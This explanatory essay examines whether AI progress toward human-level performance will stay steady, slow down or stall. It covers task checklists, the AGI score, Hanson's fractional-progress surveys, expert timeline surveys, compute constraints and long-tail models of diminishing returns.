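# Does AI progress toward human-level performance stay steady, slow down or stall as the remaining tasks get harder?

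## What it means to count progress toward human level

AI researchers have wanted since the 1950s to build machines that can do what people do. A common way to judge how close they are is to list the tasks or abilities that make up human competence and check which ones machines can handle. In this checklist framing of AI progress, human-level performance means doing the listed tasks as well as a competent person does, and progress is the percentage of them that machines can handle.

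People who accept this framing still disagree about how the percentage will change as it nears 100. It may keep climbing at the same pace, slow down because the easy items were done first, or level off with some items never done. Others think the remaining distance is shorter than the score makes it look, since small gains in accuracy can let a machine finish much longer tasks.

The disagreement affects any forecast of when AI will reach human level. Suppose machines can do 60% of the tasks on a list today and could do 40% a year ago. If they keep gaining 20 points a year, they will finish the list in two years. But the same figures also fit a pattern in which machines master a third of the remaining tasks each year, and then they will need about nine years to reach 99%. If current methods level off at 90%, nobody can forecast a completion date until somebody finds better methods.

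### Three checklists

In a 2005 article, Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed an "employment test" that AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 job titles, which includes financial examiner, dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. He took the sample from America's Job Bank, an online catalogue that listed more than 1,500 jobs according to Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and he replied that humans do all of those things, so "human-level" has to mean being able to do them.

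*What is AGI?* (2013), from the research non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts that Nilsson also amended the test to require only that machines be able to do a job, whether or not any employer gives it to them. He made the change partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested adding a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. A machine would then have to match a whole workforce, which MIRI admitted would be a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

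The second list, *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), came from AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. It contains 32 tasks that the group used in a survey of experts that year, ranging from folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee to proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. The human standard varies considerably between tasks. For translation it is a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for one of the Atari tasks it is a novice, and for the video game StarCraft 2 it is the best players alive. A machine that can do half of these tasks has therefore matched several different kinds of people, some of them very unusual.

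Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, built the third list out of psychology. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To break that down they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of statistical work on test results. It gave them ten broad abilities. Each counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the latest version of the paper gives these results:

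| Ability (maximum 10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Decoding, comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned habits do not solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2% | 4% |
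| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was uneven across abilities. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and a developer can add support for images and sound only once. Scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though AI companies had released several newer generations of models. GPT-5's 57% therefore describes the summer of 2025 and should not be treated as a current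 score.

The AGI score improves on earlier counts by testing a single system on everything. José Hernández-Orallo complained in *AI Evaluation* (2014) that AI had made impressive progress on individual tasks, but no single system could do, or learn to do, all of them. Nilsson had raised the same worry in his 2008 lecture slides. After reviewing skills such as game playing, theorem proving and speech recognition, he asked whether some combination of all these skills would add up to human-level AI, and left the question open.

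### Four shapes

Here, "the gap" means the difference between a system's score and 100%. It can be the share of items still undone or the failure rate, which is the share of attempts the system gets wrong. The gap can follow four simple patterns over time.

In the first, the score gains a fixed number of points each year, so the gap closes on a definite date. In the second, the gap shrinks by the same ratio each year. If it starts at 40% and halves every year, it is 40 ÷ 2^(*t*−1) percent in year *t*. In the third, the gap keeps shrinking toward zero, but each halving takes longer than the one before. If the gap is 40 ÷ *t* percent, for example, it falls from 40% to 20% in one year, to 10% in two more, and to 5% in another four. In the fourth, the score rises toward a ceiling below 100% that the method cannot pass. Here is one curve of each kind, with all four set to agree in the first two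 years.

| Year | Fixed yearly gain | Constant ratio | Ever slower, no limit | Ceiling at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 90% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 97.5% | 92% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 96% | just under 95% |

People can correctly describe progress in the constant-ratio column as slowing or steady, depending on whether they measure it in percentage points or ratios. The success rate rises from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the yearly gains shrink from 20 points to 10, 5 and 2.5, and the line flattens on an ordinary chart. The failure rate halves each year, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Engineers often count this kind of progress in nines. A nine is a tenfold cut in the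 failure rate, such as from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. At this rate, each nine takes about 3.3 years.

The more useful description depends on what the machine is for. Someone who must check a thousand of its letters for mistakes has 50 bad ones to find in year four and 25 in year five. The number of bad letters halves, even though the success rate rises only from 95% to 97.5%.

The word "asymptotic" is ambiguous here. A curve is asymptotic if it gets ever closer to some level without reaching it, as the curves in the last three columns all do. Two of them approach full competence, and the other approaches 95%. So a person who says that AI progress will be asymptotic might mean that machines will get as close to perfect as anyone could want, or that they will always remain well short of it. The constant-ratio curve reaches 99.99% success in year 13, the ever-slower curve reaches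 it in year 4,000, and the curve with the ceiling never does.

The shapes are hard to distinguish from early data. In the table, the curve with a ceiling is ahead of the curve that slows but has no ceiling from year three through year seven, and falls behind it in year eight. Someone who ranked the two methods by score in year five would pick the wrong one for the long run.

Projections of the AGI score depend heavily on the assumed pattern of progress, and two scores are too few to show which pattern is right. The score rose from 27% for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 57% for GPT-5, released 29 months later in August 2025. If it keeps gaining 30 points every 29 months, it passes 95% in about September 2028. If the gap to 100% instead keeps shrinking by the same proportion as when it fell from 73% to 43%, the score passes 95% in mid-2035. If long-term memory storage stays at zero while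 every other ability becomes perfect, the score stops at 90%.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) went through the missing points ability by ability and judged what kind of advance each would need, rather than extending a curve. Khoja is also a co-author of the AGI paper. They concluded that ordinary research and engineering would be enough for almost everything. The exception was memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His middle date is close to the straight line's, but it depends on a judgment about memory storage, and if that judgment is wrong, the score stops at 90%.

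### What the list leaves out

A percentage score depends on what is on the list, and the same machine would score very differently on the three above. Software that did every kind of mental work as well as a person but had no body could score at most about 64% on Nilsson's 22 sample jobs, because at least eight are plainly manual, from dishwasher to engine assembler. It could score 91% on the 32 AI Impacts tasks, since only three need a robot (folding laundry, running a 5-kilometer race and assembling LEGO sets). It could reach 100% on the AGI score, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch to measure only mental abilities. They warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

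Seven of the 32 AI Impacts tasks consist of playing games, more than twice the number that need a robot. That mix fairly reflects what AI researchers were working on in 2016, but it poorly represents what people do all day.

The score depends as much on the weights as on the items. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability 10% to favor breadth. That is a sensible default, but the psychology doesn't establish that memory storage or mathematics is worth exactly a tenth. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics made up 60% of the total and the other seven abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage alone counted for half, on the grounds that workers need to learn on the job, GPT-5 would score 32%. Khoja and Hiscott remark that the whole system is arguably only as capable as its weakest link. If the overall score were simply the lowest of the ten ability scores, it would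 be zero for both models and would show no progress between them. Equal points also don't require equal effort, since Khoja and Hiscott say that the ten points for memory storage need a breakthrough and most of the others do not.

Lists of human abilities also leave out some that nobody has thought to include. In a text for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that psychologists designed human tests to tell people apart, taking for granted the basic features of intelligence that all test takers share. The tests therefore seldom include items for these abilities, though a machine may lack them. The AGI score partly addresses this problem by including many things that people find trivially easy, but its design still had to start from a theory of how humans differ.

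Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, made the broader version of this argument in his 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox*. He argued that people discover the full size of some problems only gradually, because they have to solve one part before they can see the next. His main example was driving. A car must be able to keep to its lane before its makers can put it on the road and learn about windblown trash, and it must cope with trash before it can cover enough miles to meet emergency crews. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would put traffic cones on the hoods of self-driving cars to confuse them. As such problems emerge, he wrote, the finish line "appears to recede almost as quickly as our motion toward it".

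Suppose machines can do 60 of the 100 tasks on a checklist for human-level performance. Over the next year, researchers get machines to do ten more, and in doing so discover 15 necessary tasks that the list had missed. Machines can now do 70 of 115 tasks, so the score has risen only from 60% to about 61%.

Newman's second complaint was that some items turn out not to show what people thought they would. In 1976, as MIRI notes, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines, but programs reached that strength by methods that had little to do with general intelligence. Newman thought GPT-4's result on a college-level biology exam similarly reflected shallow reasoning on top of a vast store of knowledge. He also suspected double counting in a chart then circulating, because its achievements, such as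 handwriting recognition and reading comprehension, were all things a new employee could do in the first five minutes on the job, with no background and no revising. Success at several similar tasks, such as winning all four major tennis tournaments, is not a sign of imminent success at a very different one, such as winning the Tour de France.

Newman doubted that simply enlarging language models would give them long-term memory, and two years later GPT-5 scored zero for storing it. But reasoning scores rose from zero to seven out of ten, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were repeating the same kind of achievement. That gain owed much to a new technique, the reasoning models of 2024, so it does not refute his doubts about size alone. The larger problem is that his argument gives a reason to expect the list of tasks to grow but does not estimate by how much, and a list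 that grows slowly enough can still be finished. Newman also allowed that particular tasks may fall surprisingly fast because they need less general intelligence than people assume. In addition, anyone may add tasks afterward to avoid admitting that a machine has passed. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed their definition of AGI partly because the criteria kept shifting in this way.

Nilsson's test is the least exposed to Newman's objection, because a real job such as dishwashing or bookkeeping includes the parts that nobody has written down, and a machine that can do the job can handle those parts too. Newman took a similar view in an earlier post, *Beyond the Turing Test*, where he said the key question about AI had become whether it can hold down a job. But a count of whole jobs is a poor measure of partial progress, since a machine that does nine-tenths of a paralegal's work adds nothing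 to the count. Instead of using a list, some forecasters ask researchers what share of the distance to human level their own field has covered.

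## The linear view: extrapolating the share of the distance covered

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) set out the best-known version of this method. He had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went to a conference on probability in AI and assessed the field's progress over the two decades in between. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in a sentence. Human judges rated 2,247 video-sentence pairs and thought the sentence was true in 26.7% of them and described something salient in 7.9%. Hanson, who knew how hard the problem was, counted this as steady progress with a long way to go.

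To put a number on "a long way", he asked people who had spent at least 20 years in one subfield of AI how far it had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance from its starting point then to human-level ability. Dividing 20 years by that share gives the time for the whole distance. A share of 5% implies 400 years, with 380 remaining, and 10% implies 200 years, with 180 remaining.

Hanson himself guessed that the parts of AI that use probability had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level, with no noticeable acceleration. The few other veterans he asked at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that at current rates human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

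Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met the same question. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which the group kept updating, collects their answers. The table shows most of them, along with the number of years left, calculated from each share.

| Researcher (year) | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | Steady | 380 |
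| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| Wendy Hall (2013) | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese (2014) | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Francesca Rossi (2015) | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
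| David Kelley (2015) | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Jeff Legault (2016) | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt (2017) | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

Two answers didn't fit the pattern. Both were about constraint satisfaction, or finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Boi Faltings said computers had passed human level at it 20 years earlier. Kautz said they had been at human level 20 years earlier and had since passed it.

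Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier. In hindsight, people can define a field to include only what worked, which would inflate the share of the distance covered. But the rule leaves out any field that did not exist then.

The "no acceleration" part of Hanson's result didn't last. Of the nine respondents who commented on the pace, three saw no change, two saw a slowdown and four saw a speed-up. All four reports of a speed-up date from 2014 or later, and three of those respondents said it had happened only in the last few years. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was spreading through AI at the time. So the rate Hanson had measured in 2012 was probably changing while he was still collecting answers.

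### Hanson's case for the long-run rate

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson defended the method and still put human-level AI at least a century away. His main argument was about what he called lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big jumps rather than many small steps. If human-level AI is expected to take 200 years on average, and it depends on one breakthrough that could come in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%, which Hanson thought high enough to prepare for. If it instead depends on a great many small advances, together they will take 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, and the chance of finishing next year is practically zero.

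He thought the second picture fit the record better. Most innovations are small, he said, and even the big ones usually need many small ones to make them work. For example, the best locomotive of each period since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small part of all citations. (Citations are a weak measure here because they reflect how much attention a paper got, not how much it improved a machine.) He conceded that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten top human players at the board game Go, was a lump, but he thought it no bigger than others from the previous 70 years of computing. Earlier AI booms had also featured impressive demonstrations, and none had led to human-level AI.

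Hanson also distrusted surveys that ask AI researchers for a date, which tend to produce answers of 40 or 50 years. Psychologists have found that people thinking about something abstract and far away rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. He put more trust in researchers who have worked on one set of problems for 20 years, because they know the obstacles that remain. Such a researcher would look at AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real tasks.

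Hanson attached the condition that the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same. If they change, he said, past experience stops being relevant.

For language, they seem to have changed. In 2013 Cardie, the most optimistic respondent in the table, gave an answer that implied language processing would take another 80 years to reach human level. Twelve years later GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose standard is a well-educated adult. That is a large miss, although their test doesn't cover everything a language researcher in 1993 would have had in mind. It doesn't show that the answers on robotic grasping were just as far off, because language is the field where deep learning did best.

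### Why newcomers and veterans give different answers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked a version of Hanson's question in its larger survey of machine-learning researchers. They reported how long they had worked in their field and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) later extrapolated both Hanson's answers and these to estimate the time remaining from 2020. AI Impacts assumed that each field would keep its average past pace and that human-level AI would arrive when the median field reached human level. If a field had covered 10% of the distance in a researcher's five years there, the whole distance would take 50 years, leaving 45 from 2016 and 41 from 2020.

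| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson suggested that the 2016 answers implied earlier dates because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. Experience does seem to explain part of the difference. The median answer from the eight veterans in the 2016 survey implies 142 years, though eight people is a very small sample.

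AI Impacts offered two explanations for the effect of experience. Newcomers may overestimate the importance of recent progress, or most of the progress may be recent. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their field was speeding up, though the survey's own paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives 65%.

A speed-up alone can lead two people to different forecasts if each extrapolates from the progress they have seen. For example, a field might have been 100 units from human level 20 years ago, then covered one unit a year for 15 years and four units a year for the last five, leaving 65 units to go. A veteran of all 20 years has seen it cover 35% of the distance, which implies another 37 years. Someone who joined five years ago, when 85 units remained, has seen it cover about 24% of that, which implies another 16 years. The newcomer will be right if the recent pace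 lasts, and the veteran will be right if the field returns to its 20-year average, but neither person's experience shows which will happen.

The answers are also less consistent than the medians suggest. Answers from people who named the whole of machine learning as their field implied human-level performance in 32 years, while answers from people who named a narrow part of it implied 44. If machine learning as a whole can't reach human level until its parts do, the estimate for the whole field should be the longer one.

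Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked again in 2023, and report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median answer implied human-level performance in 19 years. The implied figure in 2016 was 40 years, so seven years of progress at a constant rate should have left 33. The remaining time instead fell by 21 years, about three times as much as a constant rate would predict, though the comparison is rough because the 2023 survey drew different people from a wider range of conferences. The typical respondent had been in the field for only five years, and 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of that time, against 17% who said the first half.

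One result from the same survey counts against Hanson's trust in veterans. Grace and colleagues also asked people directly when human-level AI would arrive, and the answers didn't differ significantly with time in the field, so whatever veterans know about the obstacles didn't lead them to give later dates.

### Progress per year and progress per unit of input

Even an accurate estimate of the share covered can mislead when effort is growing exponentially. Suppose an investor puts $1 into a fund that grows 10% a year and wants $10 billion. Reaching $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, takes about 217 years, but the other nine-tenths takes only 24 more. If the investor multiplied the elapsed time by ten at $1 billion, the forecast would be a total of 2,174 years instead of 241. Counting tenfold increases would avoid this mistake, because each one takes the same 24 years.

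Computing power grew exponentially over the decades that Hanson's respondents were looking back on. The price of a calculation fell tenfold about every 7.7 years, and the world economy grew about 3.5% a year. If "current rates" include those trends, then after 372 more years computing would be about 10^48 times cheaper and the economy, which has to pay for it, more than 10^5 times larger. The largest training run could then use some 10^53 times as much computing power as today's. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took around 10^23 operations, so that future run would use about 10^76.

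*What AI can currently do is not the story*, a 2025 article by Ege Erdil for the research group Epoch AI, uses thermodynamics to put a limit of 10^45 operations on the useful computation in all of evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence within that limit, so a forecast that engineers will use 10^31 times as much before they match a person is probably wrong. The most likely error is the assumption that the share of the distance covered rises in a straight line while the inputs multiply.

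People would probably judge that most of the progress toward human level comes near the end. By the time chimpanzees appeared, more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans had passed, and more than 90% of the growth in brain size had occurred. Yet few people would say that a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to human level.

This objection is strongest against the 372-year figure. The 2016 veterans' answers imply 142 years, which would end with a training run of about 10^43 operations, enormous but below Erdil's limit. The objection also applies, less strongly, to the estimates of a few decades, because spending on the largest models was rising too fast in the years before the survey to keep growing at that rate for another 30 years.

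A good reply is that computing power may not be what limits AI progress. If nobody would know how to build a human-level machine even with unlimited computing power, 372 years might be how long it takes to find the missing ideas. The 10^53-fold increase would happen in the meantime, but the forecast wouldn't imply that the machine needed it.

The evidence on what drives AI progress is mixed. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have moved over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, but they also gave substantial weight to researchers' effort, training data, funding and better algorithms. So many answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected respondents had misunderstood the question.

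The recent record also suggests that ideas matter. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin (2026) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on about 40 tests. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then began to rise two to three times as fast when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. Other analyses of the data show a smaller change.

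"The current rate of progress" therefore depends on both how much each increase in input improves performance and how fast the inputs grow. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power closes ten points of the gap to human level, and that 60 points remain. If computing power triples every year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.1 years and the gap closes in under 13 years. If it grows by 20% a year and the remaining tasks are just as hard, a tenfold increase takes 12.6 years and the gap closes in about 76 years.

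Both growth rates come from the present chip supply. The world's computing power is tripling every year, according to Wiblin, while the number of working machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. The rest of the growth has to come from better chips and from giving AI a larger share of the chips produced, which can't exceed 100%.

Money is another limit. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion. The cost of a given amount of computing used to fall by about 30% a year, but the rent for a common 2022 AI chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. If prices stayed flat, tripling the supply of computing power every year would require $1.8 trillion in 2027 and about $16 trillion in 2029, roughly half of what the United States produces in a year. Income is growing quickly too, and Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together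 to be earning at a rate of over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Even so, computing power could keep growing at its present rate into the 2030s only with an extraordinary economic boom, so anyone who extends today's yearly progress that far needs to explain what would replace that growth.

The same caution applies to research effort, which is also an input. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, a field must double its effort each time to keep a steady pace, and it will slow down when it runs out of people to hire. AI systems may relieve that shortage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor.

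### Tasks with no past progress to extrapolate

Linear extrapolation can't give a date for reaching human level on a task while machines still score zero, even after years, because the calculation divides by the share of the distance covered. For example, a projection from GPT-4's score of zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning on the AGI score would have given no date, but GPT-5 scored seven.

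Erdil bases his objection to Hanson's method on cases like this. He accepts that past trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence, but he objects that forecasters who use them tend to imagine future AI as present AI with fewer mistakes. To show what this can miss, he reproduces a 2016 table in which Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, so even a careful extrapolation of every line to 2025 would have missed the things people then used AI for most.

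The economist Daron Acemoglu made the same kind of forecast about economic output, estimating that AI would add about 0.7% over ten years. He starts from the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that large language models (LLMs) could affect, and estimates that 23% of those would be worth automating. That leaves 4.6% of the economy, where costs fall by about 15%. Erdil finds this estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better". But it leaves out whatever AI can't do today and will learn to do in those ten years, and Erdil expects most of the gains to come from these new abilities.

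For such tasks, Erdil would start from the human brain instead. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so about 10^24 operations are enough to train a mind if the learning method is good enough. AI companies passed that amount around 2023. Erdil thinks they also have enough data for most tasks but lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

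He then estimates how long the search for one might take. He supposes that the computing power needed to find it lies between what the field has used so far, 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and evolution's limit of 10^45, with every tenfold step equally likely. That leaves 15 to 19 steps. He expects the field to cover three of them by 2030, which gives a chance of up to 20% of finding it by then, and he halves that to 10% because the model might be wrong. He thinks the true figure is higher, since companies can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

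This gives a chance of success for tasks where Hanson's division gives nothing. But the figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that every step is equally likely, and nobody has evidence for that. Someone who thought the answer was probably in the upper half of the range could do the same calculation and get a figure close to zero.

### What researchers say when asked for a date

The simplest alternative to extrapolation is the one Hanson distrusted, which is to ask AI researchers when they expect human-level AI. AI Impacts has now done this four times, with two versions of the question. One asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when they will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave even odds:

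| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, whose 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. The newest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its dates appear in the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). The survey was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the recent advances, and only 10% of those invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its invitation list.

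The two columns can't both be right, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would have explained the difference. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and that the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs.

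Other changes of wording also move the dates. In 2023, people asked to name the year for a 50% chance put machines that can do every task 17 years away. When people were instead asked for a probability for each of several fixed years, their answers put such machines 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and not reducing the forecast to a single year, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

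Hanson could fairly cite the gap as support for his view that people answer abstract questions overconfidently, but the later dates aren't necessarily more accurate. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers cut their expected wait for machines that can do every task from 45 years to 18. Some shorter-range forecasts have also been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

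The errors are not all in the same direction, however. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers in the later surveys thought 15 were further away than the earlier respondents had.

Before estimating when every occupation would be automated, respondents had to name one that they thought would be among the last. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received more answers in computing and mathematics than in any other category, ahead of science, health care and management. That category includes AI research, the respondents' own job, whose obstacles they know best. It also includes programming, and Wiblin thinks well-specified software work is probably what AI does best. Respondents who have just pictured the last job to be automated will be thinking about the slowest item on the list when they give a date, whereas Hanson's division and the AI Impacts medians describe a typical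 one.

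## The diminishing-returns view: rarer cases and more work for each gain

A natural way to build an intelligent machine is to make it handle the most common cases first, then slightly less common ones, and to stop when it handles perhaps 99.9% of them. The computer scientist Hector Levesque calls this the "engineering strategy" in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (Nautilus, 2017), an excerpt from his book of the same name. He grants that it often works. Children, for example, learn to walk on hard floors before they try sand and ice, and they start learning language from baby talk before they can follow a televised debate.

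He thinks it works badly when events are long-tailed, meaning that some are extremely rare individually but still significant overall. In his example, a person wants to know the average of a trillion numbers and can only draw samples. The first ten draws are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1, which average 100. The average stays near 100 until about the thousandth draw, when a draw of 1 million raises it to about 1,000. After a million draws, a draw of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000, and it stays there until the person has drawn a billion numbers. The next draw is 100 trillion, which raises the average to 100,000. This is the true average, because 1,000 of the trillion numbers are that large.

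Levesque then treats each number as the deaths in one simulated year of using a new technology. The technology is meant to combat a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulations, it seems to cause 10,000 deaths a year and looks well worth adopting. One more simulation raises the estimate to 100,000 deaths a year.

The rare cases in this example matter because each one is enormous. Only about one draw in a thousand is a million or more, so a machine that handled all the smaller numbers correctly would have a success rate of 99.9%. But the smaller numbers add up to only about a thousandth of the total, so the success rate is the wrong way to measure such a machine.

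A second kind of long tail can also hold a machine back. Each rare case does only ordinary harm, but there are so many kinds of them that together they make up a substantial share of all cases.

### What each nine costs

Suppose a system meets many kinds of situation whose frequencies follow a power law, so that the *k*-th most common kind occurs with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−*a*), where *a* is a fixed number above 1. If *a* is 2, the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the most common, and the tenth is a hundredth as frequent. The closer *a* is to 1, the larger the share of cases that belong to rare kinds.

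Suppose also that the system fails at each kind of situation until it has seen one example, and handles it correctly from then on. After *n* examples it will have seen most of the kinds with a frequency above 1/*n* and few of the others. Ignoring constant factors, the frequency *k*^(−*a*) falls to 1/*n* at *k* = *n*^(1/*a*), so the system has learned roughly *n*^(1/*a*) kinds. The kinds rarer than the *k*th together make up a share of cases proportional to *k*^(−(*a*−1)). Substituting *n*^(1/*a*) for *k* gives a failure rate proportional to *n*^(−(*a*−1)/*a*).

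If *a* is 2, the failure rate falls as *n*^(−1/2), so one more nine takes 100 times as much data. If *a* is 1.25, it falls as *n*^(−1/5), and one more nine takes 100,000 times as much. With the constant factors put back in, the failure rates are:

| Examples seen | Failure rate if *a* = 2 | Failure rate if *a* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.069% | 6.8% |
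| 100 million | 0.0069% | 2.7% |
| 10 billion | 0.00069% | 1.1% |

The same numbers show why engineers can't simply write a rule for each case. If *a* is 2, rules for the 60 most common kinds of case are enough for a 99% success rate. The tenth rule covers 0.6% of cases and the hundredth only 0.006%, so new rules soon add little, but by then the earlier ones cover most cases. If *a* is 1.25, reaching 99% takes about 57 million rules.

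If a system learns more slowly and needs 100 examples of each kind instead of one, it needs 100 times as much data to reach any given failure rate. But each further nine of reliability still multiplies the data needed by the same factor.

The formula's most important assumption is that nothing learned in one situation transfers to another. A person who has braked for a fallen tree doesn't need to have seen a fallen lamppost to brake for one. If a system can generalize in this way, one example removes many kinds of failure, and the failure rate falls faster than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that new kinds of situation don't keep appearing and that a fix never breaks anything that used to work. If either assumption is wrong, progress is slower than predicted.

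### Diminishing returns can look steady

In this model each example helps less than the one before, but the yearly pace depends on how fast the examples accumulate. If the data grow tenfold a year, a system with *a* = 2 gains a nine every two years, and a system with *a* = 1.25 gains one every five years. Each system's failure rate falls by its own constant ratio every year, so both follow the constant-ratio curve. Andrej Karpathy calls this kind of progress the "march of nines", a phrase from his work on self-driving cars.

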